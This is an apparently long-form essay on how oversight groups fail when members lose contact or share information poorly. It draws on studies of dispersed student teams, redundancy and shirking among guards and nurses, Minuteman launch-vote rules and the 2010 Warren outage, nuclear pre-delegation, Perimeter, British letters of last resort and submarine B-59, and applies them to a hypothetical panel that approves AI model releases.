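Communication sometimes failed in only one direction. A student named Paul left a teammate, Don, off his mailing list by mistake and sent six messages that Don never saw. Don's messages still reached Paul, so Don was like the server that could send but not receive. When Don proposed an online meeting place without mentioning the one Paul had suggested, Paul took this as resentment. Paul later found and corrected the wrong address, but still described the episode as a power struggle.

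This persistence would be a problem for an oversight quorum. People may keep the opinions they formed while a connection was down even after it returns, whereas a computer that rejoins its cluster can replace its old records with the correct ones. Seven of Cramton's 13 teams split into hostile factions, and some members refused to share work with partners at another site or to put those partners' names on it.

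Announcing an absence helps only if the others remember it. One student told her team she would be away during the spring holiday, but her teammates still sent her urgent requests while she was gone. An oversight panel could record absences in the system that collects votes, so that a request to an absent member immediately goes to a deputy. It could also ask members to answer every request, even if only to say they have seen it and are undecided. Such a reply wouldn't count as a vote, but it would show that the request had arrived.

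Cramton had no comparison group of teams working in one place, so the study can't show how many of these problems came from distance. Many of the students were strangers with different course requirements, and they used the unreliable technology of the time. Cramton also used the same messages to develop the categories of problems and to count the problems. Particular information problems had no obvious link to the teams' grades. One team with serious information problems exchanged only 65 messages, gave distant partners the benefit of the doubt and earned the second-highest average grade. The study is good evidence that people misread silence in these ways, though it gives little indication of how often professional overseers would.

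Even short delays can interfere with understanding. Krauss and Fussell, whose 1990 work Cramton quotes, reported that a 1.6-second delay made it harder for speakers to refer efficiently to what they were discussing. In one of the student teams, the members in Australia always seemed to be about 25 minutes behind the online conversation. A teammate blamed slow transmission between the continents, an explanation Cramton found plausible but couldn't confirm. The Australians' answers came after the Americans had moved to another subject, so to the Australians it would have looked as if the Americans were ignoring them.

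On a delayed channel, a "yes" to one proposal may arrive just after somebody has made another, so it can seem to answer the new one. Overseers can prevent this confusion by numbering their decisions and quoting the number in every reply.

### Facts that only one member has

Overseers who understand every message may still make a bad decision if each has facts that the others lack. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", in which the best choice becomes clear only when the members combine their separate facts. In a series of experiments that Cramton reviews, Garold Stasser and colleagues found that groups meeting face to face spend most of their discussion on facts that everybody knows. The groups overlook facts that only one person has, and make worse decisions as a result.

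Stasser's explanation is partly about probability. As an invented example, suppose each member of a three-person panel has a 40% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know, and each mention is independent. A fact all three know has a 78% chance of coming up, because any of them can mention it, compared with 40% for a fact only one knows. If the case for a shutdown depends on three facts, each known to a different member, the chance that all three come up is only 6%. Even if a fact is mentioned, members who didn't already know it may pay less attention to it.

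Text-based communication seems to make this worse. Cramton cites three experiments in which groups discussed a problem either face to face or by typing to one another in real time. The typing groups exchanged less information, took longer and focused more on what everyone already knew. In one line of this research, that bias grew when the groups had more information to handle.

A later study by Warkentin and colleagues gave dispersed student groups three weeks to write messages at their own pace, while face-to-face groups had 25 minutes. The dispersed groups still shared fewer of the facts that only one member had, but the difference was not statistically significant. The extra time may have offset part of the disadvantage, but the study changed the time and the technology together, so their effects can't be separated. Participants in these experiments also received their facts in a packet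 of clues, whereas overseers first have to find the relevant facts, often among thousands of irrelevant ones.

People may not realise they have different information. In experiments by Rolv Blakar and colleagues, one family member described a route through a city while another tried to follow it on a map. The researchers had secretly given them different maps, so the task was impossible. Some participants blamed themselves or their partner for explaining the route badly, while others began to question the maps. The researchers concluded that blaming the situation tended to lead to better solutions, because it drew attention to what needed to change.

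Before anyone argues for a decision, an oversight panel could ask each member to list the facts that only they have. If members also gave separate verdicts, the panel could see which fact had changed somebody's mind.

### Can adding people make a system less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) recommends Sagan's paper to computer security specialists and summarises its three reasons. The first is common-cause failure, since an added guard may share the others' weaknesses or be an insider who helps the attackers. The second is shirking, in which each guard relies on the others to stay alert. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation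 that feels better protected takes greater risks.

Shirking has to be severe before it makes two independent checkers worse than one. If one person working alone misses 5% of errors, two people who each miss 10% because they rely on each other will together miss 1%. The pair does worse than the single checker only if each person misses more than about 22%, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05.

Adding a second nurse can make the procedure worse if the second check is primed. Suppose the first nurse, expecting a second check, takes less care and misses 6% of errors instead of 5%, and the second nurse always accepts the first's answer. The pair then misses 6%, more than the first nurse would miss working alone. Shirking is therefore much more dangerous when combined with common-cause failure than it is alone.

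The hospital studies support a weaker claim than Sagan's. They suggest that a second person often adds much less protection than the multiplication predicts, and sometimes none that researchers can detect. They don't show that a second nurse increases errors, and the older comparison found fewer errors with double-checking. The studies also don't separate the causes. A nurse who accepts a colleague's answer may be relying on that colleague to be careful, or the colleague's suggestion may affect what the nurse sees.

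Some of Cramton's students seem to have relied on others in the same way. Two American members of one team complained that their Canadian partners had not been in touch, and at least one other member who had received a Canadian message didn't correct them. Cramton didn't establish why. That student may have expected someone else to speak up or may not have noticed the mistake.

Guards also differ from nurses because one armed guard who turns against a facility can cause harm immediately, so each additional guard is another possible attacker. Sagan's concern about insiders therefore applies less to a two-of-three quorum than to an emergency stop that anybody can press.

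Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a simple security system, added guards, and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation like this can show that Sagan's argument is consistent and under what conditions more guards reduce security, but not that real facilities meet those conditions, because its results depend on the behaviour the modeller assumed.

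Overcompensation is the hardest of the three to test by watching checkers, because it happens in the decisions of the organisation that relies on them. A hospital might give its nurses more patients because every dose has a second check. A company might submit riskier AI models for release because a panel will examine them. If the panel halves the chance that a dangerous model gets through, but the company submits twice as many dangerous models, as many will reach the public as before. To detect this, researchers would have to count what the company submits as well as what the panel approves.

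## How Minuteman launch votes work when a control centre is cut off

The crews who control America's land-based nuclear missiles check one another at two levels. Within a control centre, two officers must act together to send a launch command. Crews in other centres can then support or cancel the command, but only while their links to the missiles work. If those links fail, crews who object to a launch can't stop it.

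The US Air Force keeps Minuteman III missiles in underground silos on the Great Plains. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch control centres. Each centre is normally responsible for ten missiles but can monitor and command all 50. The crews still work in pairs on 24-hour shifts, 60 feet underground (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

### Votes and cancellations

Normally only the president can order a launch, though presidents have at times pre-delegated that authority to military commanders. A launch then takes four steps:

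1. The order reaches the control centres as a coded message, and both officers in each crew check that it is authentic.
2. The crew unlocks the missiles with a code contained in the order.
3. The two officers turn their keys at the same moment, which sends one "launch vote" to the missiles. In the centre described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person couldn't turn both.
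4. A second crew, in another centre or aboard an airborne command post, sends another vote, and the missiles launch.

The unlocking code in step 2 dates from 1977. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, wanted to let one officer sleep on duty, which weakened the two-person rule. To compensate, it removed the unlocking code from the centres, so that a crew would receive the code only with a launch order. This account comes from an official history of the command quoted by Bruce Blair (2015), a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s who later studied nuclear command at Princeton and became the best-known critic of these arrangements.

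Other crews can cancel a command as well as support it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) require a crew that detects an attempt to unlock or launch missiles to start cancelling it immediately, unless the crew has an authentic order.

This veto is limited because a crew could misuse it to block a genuine order. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article by a missile base's public affairs office, Wiese quotes an officer who says several centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. The officer also says, "One crew can't launch by themselves."

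That is true as long as the other crews can respond. The 1996 rules also describe a "one-vote timer", which gives the other centres time to notice a launch command from a single centre and cancel it. If none of them does, the single vote is enough. Blair's letter, published on Arms Control Wonk as *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), explains that one crew could launch up to 50 missiles if its centre was the only survivor of an attack, or if the other crews took no action for another reason, such as confusion or negligence.

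For missiles that a crew has already unlocked, the rules work as follows:

| What the centres do | Result |
|---|---|
| Two centres vote to launch | The missiles launch |
| One votes to launch and another cancels | No launch |
| Several vote to launch and one tries to cancel | The missiles launch |
| One votes to launch and the others are silent | The missiles launch when the timer runs out |

A launch therefore needs a vote from only one of the five control centres if nobody objects, and from at least two if somebody does. The lower threshold adds little risk as long as the centres fail independently, but if a single fault cut off four centres, none of them could cancel an unauthorised vote from the fifth.

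### If no crew answers

The missiles also have a default for when all the crews seem to be dead. According to a 2020 Air Force Magazine description quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, the crews receive a prompt every six hours. If they don't respond within ten minutes, the missiles start listening for commands from an airborne command post.

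A missed prompt does not launch the missiles. They still need a valid code, which somebody aboard the aircraft has to decide to send. Some readers mistook this arrangement for an automatic launch system like Perimeter, which is often attributed to the Soviet Union. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian quoted by The War Zone, added that any other control centre could answer the prompt, and that no command post was in the air waiting for a call.

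Silence therefore changes who can give the missiles an order, but an aircraft crew still has to give it, which makes this default much safer than the one-vote timer's. The 1996 rules also forbid crews to let the "hold-off timer" for airborne control, probably the same mechanism, reach zero without authorisation.

The U.S. Air Force rules also tell crews what to do as centres lose contact with the missiles:

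- If at least two centres can monitor and cancel, operations continue as normal.
- If only one centre can, its crew must erase the launch codes it holds and keep only the code for cancelling. Both officers must stay awake.
- If this happens at a heightened level of readiness, the lone centre may keep its launch codes. A second crew then joins the first, so that four officers are on duty in the centre, and both crews must check any launch order.
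- If no centre can monitor a missile, a team must go to the silo and lock the missile in a safe position by hand, unless it had already entered a mode that prevents launch.

In peacetime, a centre that loses contact with its neighbours can therefore no longer start a launch but can still stop one. A second crew is a sensible substitute for a second centre because it restores the extra pair of people who must agree, although one strike could kill both crews. The last rule depends on how quickly a team can drive to a silo. A squadron's 50 missiles are spread over a wide area, and a network fault can affect all of them at once.

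### The outage of 23 October 2010

Such a fault occurred at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* draws on Air Force records, including transcripts of telephone calls from that night. Shortly before 2 a.m., a lieutenant rang a support centre to say that the crews had lost contact with 50 missiles, and admitted having no idea what was happening. At 3:17 a.m. an officer woke a colonel to report the problem, and began by saying that "nothing has inadvertently launched and nobody is dead".

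About ten hours before the outage, a maintenance worker had installed a new circuit card in a computer that helped control the missiles. The card came loose by a sixteenth of an inch. The five centres normally take turns asking the missiles for their status. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that one centre began transmitting in the wrong time slot. An Air Force spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the resulting jam was like 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

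This was a common-cause failure. The squadron had five centres so that it could still operate if it lost some of them, but they shared a channel. A centre that transmitted out of turn could block that channel for all the others, and so do more harm than one that had gone completely silent.

The crews took about 45 minutes to find and isolate the fault. They switched control of all 50 missiles to one centre, then reconnected the other centres except one, which stayed offline for investigation. Security teams spent several hours checking every silo and found no sign of tampering.

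Air Force investigators found that similar failures had briefly left crews unable to monitor a whole squadron on 5 June 1998, during work on circuit cards, and again on 28 August that year. The documents that VICE News reviewed after the 2010 outage proposed a permanent hardware fix.

### Two accounts of the danger

The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) said that backup systems could have fired them, but that nobody had activated these systems because the country was not on high alert. Thomas also said there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch.

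Blair disagreed on both points. He first objected, in NBC News' *Glitch disrupts Air Force nuke communications*, that the crews couldn't have launched the missiles and that the airborne backup wasn't in position to do so either. This is compatible with the officials' statement if they meant that an aircraft could have taken off, reached the area and then taken over. In that case, Blair and the officials disagree about how long a launch would have taken.

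His second objection is more serious. In an article for Time the following month, he argued that people had worried too much about whether the missiles could still launch and too little about whether the crews could still stop a launch. His argument runs as follows:

1. During the outage, the crews could neither detect nor cancel an unauthorised launch command.
2. Such a command might have reached the missiles just before the outage, from a rogue crew, or during it, from an outsider who had found another way in.
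3. The missiles would have waited for "30 minutes or so" to give the crews a chance to cancel.
4. No crew could have cancelled in that time, and security teams could not have reached all 50 silos to disable the missiles by hand.
5. The missiles would then have launched, and nobody could have recalled or destroyed them in flight.

Blair called this a remote, worst-case scenario. He acknowledged that the missiles would not have accepted a command without the right unlocking codes, which the military guards closely. But he pointed out that unauthorised people had gained access to such codes before, and argued that an insider might supply them.

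Reports also conflict on how much the crews could monitor. An Air Force spokesman told the Associated Press that they could still monitor the missiles' security. According to The Atlantic's original report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), the intrusion alarms were offline. Thomas told Cronk that the crews had received information they couldn't verify, and an official told the Los Angeles Times that teams had hurried to the silos to make sure nobody had broken in. These two statements suggest that any remaining monitoring was unreliable.

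### Was there really a 30-minute timer?

The Air Force's statement that one crew can't launch alone seems to rule out Blair's third step, since a single command would wait for a second vote that never came. But the Air Force's own safety rules require the one-vote timer to last at least 30 minutes on the version of the ground system installed at Warren, and at least six hours on another version. The timer sets a deadline for cancelling a single vote, which would serve no purpose if that vote could never take effect without a second.

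The 30-minute minimum in the rules matches Blair's figure. He had described single-vote launches two years before the outage, so he didn't invent the idea to explain it. But the rules were 14 years old when the outage happened, and they set only a minimum, leaving the actual setting to the command in charge of the missiles.

The timer setting would have made a large difference. With a 30-minute timer and a 45-minute outage, any single vote that reached the missiles in the first 15 minutes would have taken effect before contact returned. The crews could have cancelled a later vote if they noticed it in time. With a one-hour timer, they would have had at least 15 minutes after contact returned to cancel any vote sent during the outage.

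Three other facts would help to settle the dispute:

- Whether the missiles reacted to the loss of contact. The 1996 rules mention modes in which a missile can't launch, and a missile that had entered one of these would have been safe without any cancellation.
- Whether the crews had another way to cancel. According to the rules, aircraft crews transmit cancelling commands during tests, so an aircraft in the right place might have been able to do so that night.
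- Whether anyone could have obtained valid unlocking codes. Without them, a single vote would have had no effect, however long the outage lasted.

President Obama ordered an investigation into whether an outsider could hack the nuclear arsenal and launch an attack. The resulting 88-page report, "Red Domino", dates from December 2011 and was still classified when VICE News wrote about it in 2017. Blair wrote in an article, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), that the investigators had found weaknesses, including one that hackers could have used to disable missiles for days or weeks. Robert Morris, a retired colonel who co-wrote the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". The weakness Blair described would have prevented launches, so even if he is right about it, it doesn't confirm his scenario of an unauthorised launch.

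The public evidence supports Blair's account of the mechanism better than it supports his alarm about that night. A launch would have required someone with valid codes to send a command during a short, accidental outage. The chance of both happening together was tiny if they were independent, but someone planning an unauthorised launch would have a reason to cause an outage too. The claim that there was never any danger therefore depends on the codes and on safeguards the Air Force has not explained, not on the requirement for two votes.

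### When silence counts as consent

Suppose the invented company let any one member of its panel approve the release of an AI model, with a 30-minute wait in which either of the others could object. The rule looks cautious while all three are in contact, because every member has a veto. But the head of safety can't object from the plane, and if a network fault also cuts off the head of security, the outside director can release the model with nobody able to veto it.

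The other possible default is for a single approval to lapse unless a second person supports it. That would suit the company, which loses little if a release has to wait for the plane to land. For nuclear missiles it would be a serious weakness, because an enemy who destroyed four of a squadron's five centres would prevent the fifth from launching any of the squadron's 50 missiles. Only the airborne command post could then launch them. The single-vote rule makes such an attack less attractive.

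A missile receives the same silence whether an enemy has destroyed the other centres or a circuit card has come loose. Computers in a cluster have the same problem when a member stops responding. People outside the squadron usually know whether a war has started. The 1996 rules make some use of this by letting a lone centre keep its launch codes only at heightened readiness. But erasing the codes in one centre doesn't cancel a vote that the missiles have already received.

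A longer timer would help with that if it gave the crews enough time to repair the link or send people to disable the missiles by hand. At Warren in 2010, the repair took about 45 minutes and visiting all the silos took several hours, so 30 minutes was too short for either. Six hours would have been enough for the repair and perhaps for the visits. But a lone crew with a genuine order would then have to wait six hours to carry it out, and a second attack might destroy the missiles in the meantime.

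The timer could have different settings in peace and war. Before certain tests, U.S. Air Force rules require crews to command an "infinite time delay" at every missile in the squadron that is not taking part, and either confirm that each missile has accepted it or lock that missile by hand. If this delay applies to single votes, as seems likely, the Air Force could use it throughout peacetime and restore the ordinary timer in a crisis. A single vote would then never take effect during an accidental outage. But a surprise attack might cut the links before anyone changed the setting, leaving a surviving crew unable to launch without a second vote.

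## When nuclear forces lose contact with their leaders

The Minuteman rules govern what crews may do with a launch order, but an enemy could kill the people who give such orders or cut their links to the forces. Officers with working weapons would then have to decide what the silence meant. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma, because nuclear weapons must always work when the country's legitimate leaders order their use and never work otherwise.

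While leaders can reach their forces, requiring a code from the president allows a weapon to be used when the president orders it and keeps it locked otherwise. Once the link breaks, these aims conflict. If the weapon stays locked, an enemy can disarm the country by destroying its capital. If officers can unlock it themselves, a broken cable may put them in a position to start a war by mistake.

### How much silence proves

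Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. An attack would silence the link to the capital 90% of the time, and ordinary faults silence it on 0.1% of the other days. (These numbers are invented.) Ten million such days would include 1,000 attacks, 900 of them with a silent link. They would also include about 10,000 ordinary days with a silent link. An officer who finds the link dead is therefore living through one of about 10,900 silent days, of which only 900 are attacks:

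P(attack, given silence) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 8%

Given the silence, an attack is about 800 times more likely than it was that morning, but a fault is still eleven times more likely than an attack. Launching on this evidence alone would make sense only if failing to retaliate were more than eleven times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. That judgment is hard to defend, because retaliation doesn't undo the attack.

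The answer depends heavily on how often the link fails by itself:

| Ordinary days on which the link fails | Chance that silence means an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

Silence on a more reliable link is stronger evidence of an attack, so improving the equipment also makes its rare faults more dangerous. Officers may also not know how often their link fails. Three years without a fault are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as one day in 370 or one close to zero. When the link goes silent, the chance of an attack could therefore be 3% or well above 90%.

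If, in a crisis, the officers already thought an attack had a 1 in 100 chance of coming that day, silence on the original link would raise their estimate to 90%. But if the crisis also made the link fail ten times as often, because of heavier traffic or conventional fighting, their estimate would rise to only about 48%.

### The dead lines of 24 November 1961

During the Berlin crisis, Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, had to decide what a loss of contact meant. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a report for the Washington Star, describes what happened at its headquarters in Omaha. At 5 a.m. a display board indicated trouble at the two large radar stations that watched the Arctic for Soviet missiles. The officers on duty knew that an enemy might well destroy these stations first. They tried to check with the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found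 those lines dead too.

A Soviet attack and a technical failure both seemed unlikely. Intelligence officers had seen no Soviet preparations for an attack, and thought attacking would leave the Soviet Union open to destruction. But the command had duplicate circuits, which in theory made it impossible to lose contact with the radar stations and Colorado Springs at the same time. General Thomas Power, the commander, ordered all bombers on alert to taxi to their runways. The lines came back after just over four minutes, and the bombers never took off.

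The backup lines all ran together at one point, and the trouble occurred there. The officers thus had one piece of evidence that looked like two. If two independent lines each fail on one ordinary day in 1,000, they fail together on one day in a million, and losing both would mean an attack with a probability of about 99%. If both pass through one relay station that fails on one day in 1,000, losing both is no more informative than losing one, and the probability is 8% again. (This assumes that an attack would silence both lines 90% of the time.)

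Later accounts add details but differ on the cause. Disaster-Wise's blog post *DEFCON Diaries* (2014) gives the date and traces the failure to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* blames an AT&T switch in Colorado. Fryklund's sources called it a design mistake and would not disclose the exact cause. These explanations are compatible, since a technician could have caused the fault and the shared route would have made it a total failure.

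The accounts also differ on how the officers learned that there was no attack. Disaster-Wise says they learned by short-wave radio, Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung says a bomber contacted one of the radar stations directly, and Fryklund wrote only that the lines came back. The difference matters because a channel independent of the lines would have settled the question even if the fault had lasted an hour.

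Power's response suited the evidence, because moving bombers to a runway does little harm if the alarm is false and saves time if it is real. According to Fryklund, even if Power had ordered the bombers into the air, they would have turned back unless they received a further order to attack, and officials would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. Having bombers turn back when they hear nothing protects well against an accidental war, but an enemy could have turned the whole force around by cutting the radio links.

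### Authority handed down in advance

In 1957 President Eisenhower secretly authorised some military commanders to use nuclear weapons in specific circumstances if they couldn't reach him, a practice known as pre-delegation. The United States also has a line of succession to the presidency, but many of the successors work in Washington and might die in the same attack as the president. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, said in 1981 that the successors, apart from the secretaries of defence and state, knew almost nothing about nuclear command. A general far from the capital who already had the codes and plans was more likely to be alive and prepared.

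The arrangement's weakness was its condition that the president be out of reach. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon around 1960, later wrote that the Pacific commander in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. That commander had in turn passed the authority down to officers on ships and bases in the western Pacific, who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. Losing contact was practically no evidence of an attack because it happened so often. The remaining safeguard was the requirement for specific circumstances, and the officer who was cut off judged whether it was met.

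A later plan, code-named Furtherance, authorised a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or missing. It applied whoever the attackers were, even if they had used conventional weapons. The plan stayed in force until October 1968, when President Johnson approved new instructions for a limited response against the country responsible.

The government kept pre-delegation so secret that a retired vice admiral, Gerald Miller, told Congress in 1976 that he seriously doubted Eisenhower had delegated the authority. Officials released the first documents about it in 1998. Ellsberg considered the secrecy paradoxical, since an enemy who doesn't know about the delegation has no reason to think that killing the president would fail to prevent retaliation. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that pre-delegation might frustrate a surprise attack but raised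 the risk that a confused or unauthorised officer would use a weapon.

It is unknown whether any American commander holds such authority today. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote that President Clinton quietly reduced it around 1993 but left the codes in military hands. A State Department advisory board reported in 2016 that the authority no longer existed, but added that arrangements for unreachable leaders, the only case in which Eisenhower's instructions were needed, "might be an exception".

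### Perimeter and its duty officers

The Soviet leadership also feared decapitation, an attack that destroys a country's leaders before they can respond. To counter this threat, it developed Perimeter, a system of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the physicist Pavel Podvig, explains that these rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch even if their crews were dead.

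Soviet engineers tested the broadcast link on 13 November 1984. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes how one missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and, about forty minutes later, an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. The test showed that the broadcast worked, but not who would decide to start it.

Under the 2001 chapter's description, a command centre that has lost the country's leader may order a launch only if three conditions hold:

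- The leader has given permission in advance, probably along with a "preliminary command" that connects the communication system so that it can carry a launch order.
- Sensors have registered nuclear explosions on national territory.
- The equipment confirms that communication with the leader is lost.

The leaders' own quorum applies when they issue the preliminary command. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the duty officer would connect the political and military leaders in a conference call, which probably had to include the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Outsiders don't know exactly who must take part, but Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet leader couldn't order a launch alone. The leaders could agree while they were still in contact, and a surviving post could later act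 on their agreement. Because the preliminary command doesn't launch anything, they could also issue it on fairly weak evidence.

Requiring explosions as well as silence makes the evidence of an attack far stronger. Suppose that sensors would register explosions in 95% of attacks, and wrongly register them on one ordinary day in 1,000. In the example with an 8% chance of attack after silence, a detection would raise the chance to about 99%, and no detection would lower it to less than 0.5%. This works only if the sensors and the link fail independently. A single accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow could trigger the sensors and cut the link at the same time. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single detonation, assuming it was an accident, but an explosion in Moscow could have killed them.

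Most myths about Perimeter concern whether a person had to make the last decision. The designers did consider an automatic version that, once activated, would have launched the command rockets unless somebody sent an order to stop within a set time. The 2001 chapter reports that the Soviet Union rejected this plan, partly because the order to stop might fail to take effect, in which case the rockets would launch. Podvig's later work draws on Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss switching on an automatic mode in a crisis and warning the other side. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and he concludes that the system never operated automatically.

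Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers in a bunker beneath the Ural Mountains. They resemble an oversight quorum, but Podvig writes that it is unknown how much autonomy such operators would have. If they were ordered to launch whenever all the conditions held, they could do little more than confirm that the instruments were working. If they could refuse, they were a real safeguard, but they would have had to decide without being able to ask a superior what had happened.

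### Letters in a submarine's safe

Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The prime minister can reportedly order the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use personal judgement, or to join an allied navy. Nobody has published a letter, so the instructions are unknown.

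Before opening the safe, the commander has to establish that the government no longer exists. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This is a sensible test because a fault in the navy's transmitters wouldn't take a civilian station off the air. However, a damaged aerial on the submarine could prevent the crew from receiving either the navy's signals or Radio 4.

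The main protection is that the crew has time. A submarine that the enemy can't find loses little by waiting for days and trying other channels, whereas a missile in a silo may not survive the next hour. The commander also can't fire alone, because other crew members have to take part. But the crew can launch without receiving a code from outside, so the procedure depends more on their discipline than the American or Soviet ones do.

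The three answers compare as follows:

| | Who decides | On what evidence | What stops a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-delegation | A commander whom the president authorised beforehand | Loss of contact and specified circumstances, as the commander judges them | The limits in the instructions and the commander's judgement |
| Perimeter | Officers at a surviving command post, with unknown freedom to refuse | Advance permission, nuclear explosions and loss of the leader | All three conditions must hold, and a person must give the order |
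| Britain's letters | The prime minister in advance, or the commander if the letter says so | Prolonged silence and checks on whether the country still functions | Time to wait, the crew's cooperation, and possibly an order not to fire |

All three systems separate the decision from the facts that should inform it. A prime minister who writes a letter in peacetime doesn't know who will attack, or why, and can't change the order afterwards. An American commander knows more about the attack but may know nothing about what the president wanted. Perimeter comes closest to connecting the decision with the facts, because the leaders give permission during the crisis and the survivors check that an attack has happened.

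### What happened aboard submarine B-59

In October 1962 the Soviet navy relied on a much simpler arrangement. Four diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know about. Stricker's *Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the submarines and later recalled a vice-admiral's spoken instructions. He said the captains could fire the torpedo if an attack holed the hull, either under water or on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. They needed no contact with Moscow if the hull was holed, so this too was pre-delegation.

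On 27 October American warships found one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, and the US Navy's message called the charges "harmless". According to the National Security Archive (2012), a private group that collects declassified documents, the captains said in later interviews that they never received the description, but Peace News writes that B-59 did. Either way, a crew under water could hardly tell a practice charge from the start of an attack.

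The best-known account of the next few hours comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes temperatures of 45 to 50 degrees, foul air and officers fainting one after another. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had failed to reach the General Staff. After a heavier explosion, he ordered the nuclear torpedo readied and shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there." He then calmed down, consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface.

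The silence from Moscow gave Savitsky only weak evidence of war. In his 1997 speech, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov said that the submarines' communications with headquarters were unreliable throughout. The crews followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio. The explosions were much stronger evidence of war, but the people who set them off were trying to avoid a battle.

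The best-known part of the story is Arkhipov's refusal to consent. Sullivan's *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba* (Washington Post, October 2002) attributes to Orlov the claim that three officers had to approve a launch, and that two wanted to fire but the third refused. Later retellings disagree on the rule. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) applies it to every captain in the group but calls the details controversial. The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the decision to two officers on the other three boats and to three on B-59.

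The people who were closest to the events describe something less orderly:

| Source | Position | What he described | A rule of three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov's recollections | On board, but not on the tower | An order under water to ready the torpedo, then a consultation and a decision to surface | Not mentioned |
| Arkhipov's speech | On the tower with Savitsky | Aircraft gunfire and searchlights after surfacing, which could have led the captain to dive and fight | Not mentioned |
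| Ketov's interview in 2012 | Captain of another submarine | An order after surfacing to dive and ready the torpedo, which Arkhipov stopped | Not mentioned |

In Ketov's version, reported in the National Security Archive's review of the testimony (2022), the captain, Savitsky, was dazzled on the conning tower, thought the war had begun and tried to go below. A signals officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

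Two more men from B-59, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, support parts of both stories. According to Peace News's summary of their memories, drawn from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, Savitsky gave the order once under water and again after surfacing, and the second time he did get down to the control room before Arkhipov shouted to him to stop. Peace News also states the three-officer rule as fact, but doesn't attribute it to either man.

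Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that the other submarine commanders, who knew Savitsky, didn't believe he would have given such an order. But they weren't on board, and they had tried for almost forty years to suppress the story. Their draft report to Moscow left out any incident on B-59. Arkhipov's speech is hard to rely on for a similar reason. He was angry about a newspaper's account of the affair, and he discussed the danger of a dive at length without mentioning the nuclear torpedo or his own part.

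The testimony makes it likely that Savitsky gave some kind of order and that Arkhipov helped to stop it. The evidence for a formal vote is much weaker. The rule is missing from Orlov's published account, from the instructions Ketov remembered, and from the written battle instructions Arkhipov quoted, although those covered conventional weapons. Soviet records of the operation could still confirm the rule, but in 2022 the National Security Archive was waiting for Russia to declassify them.

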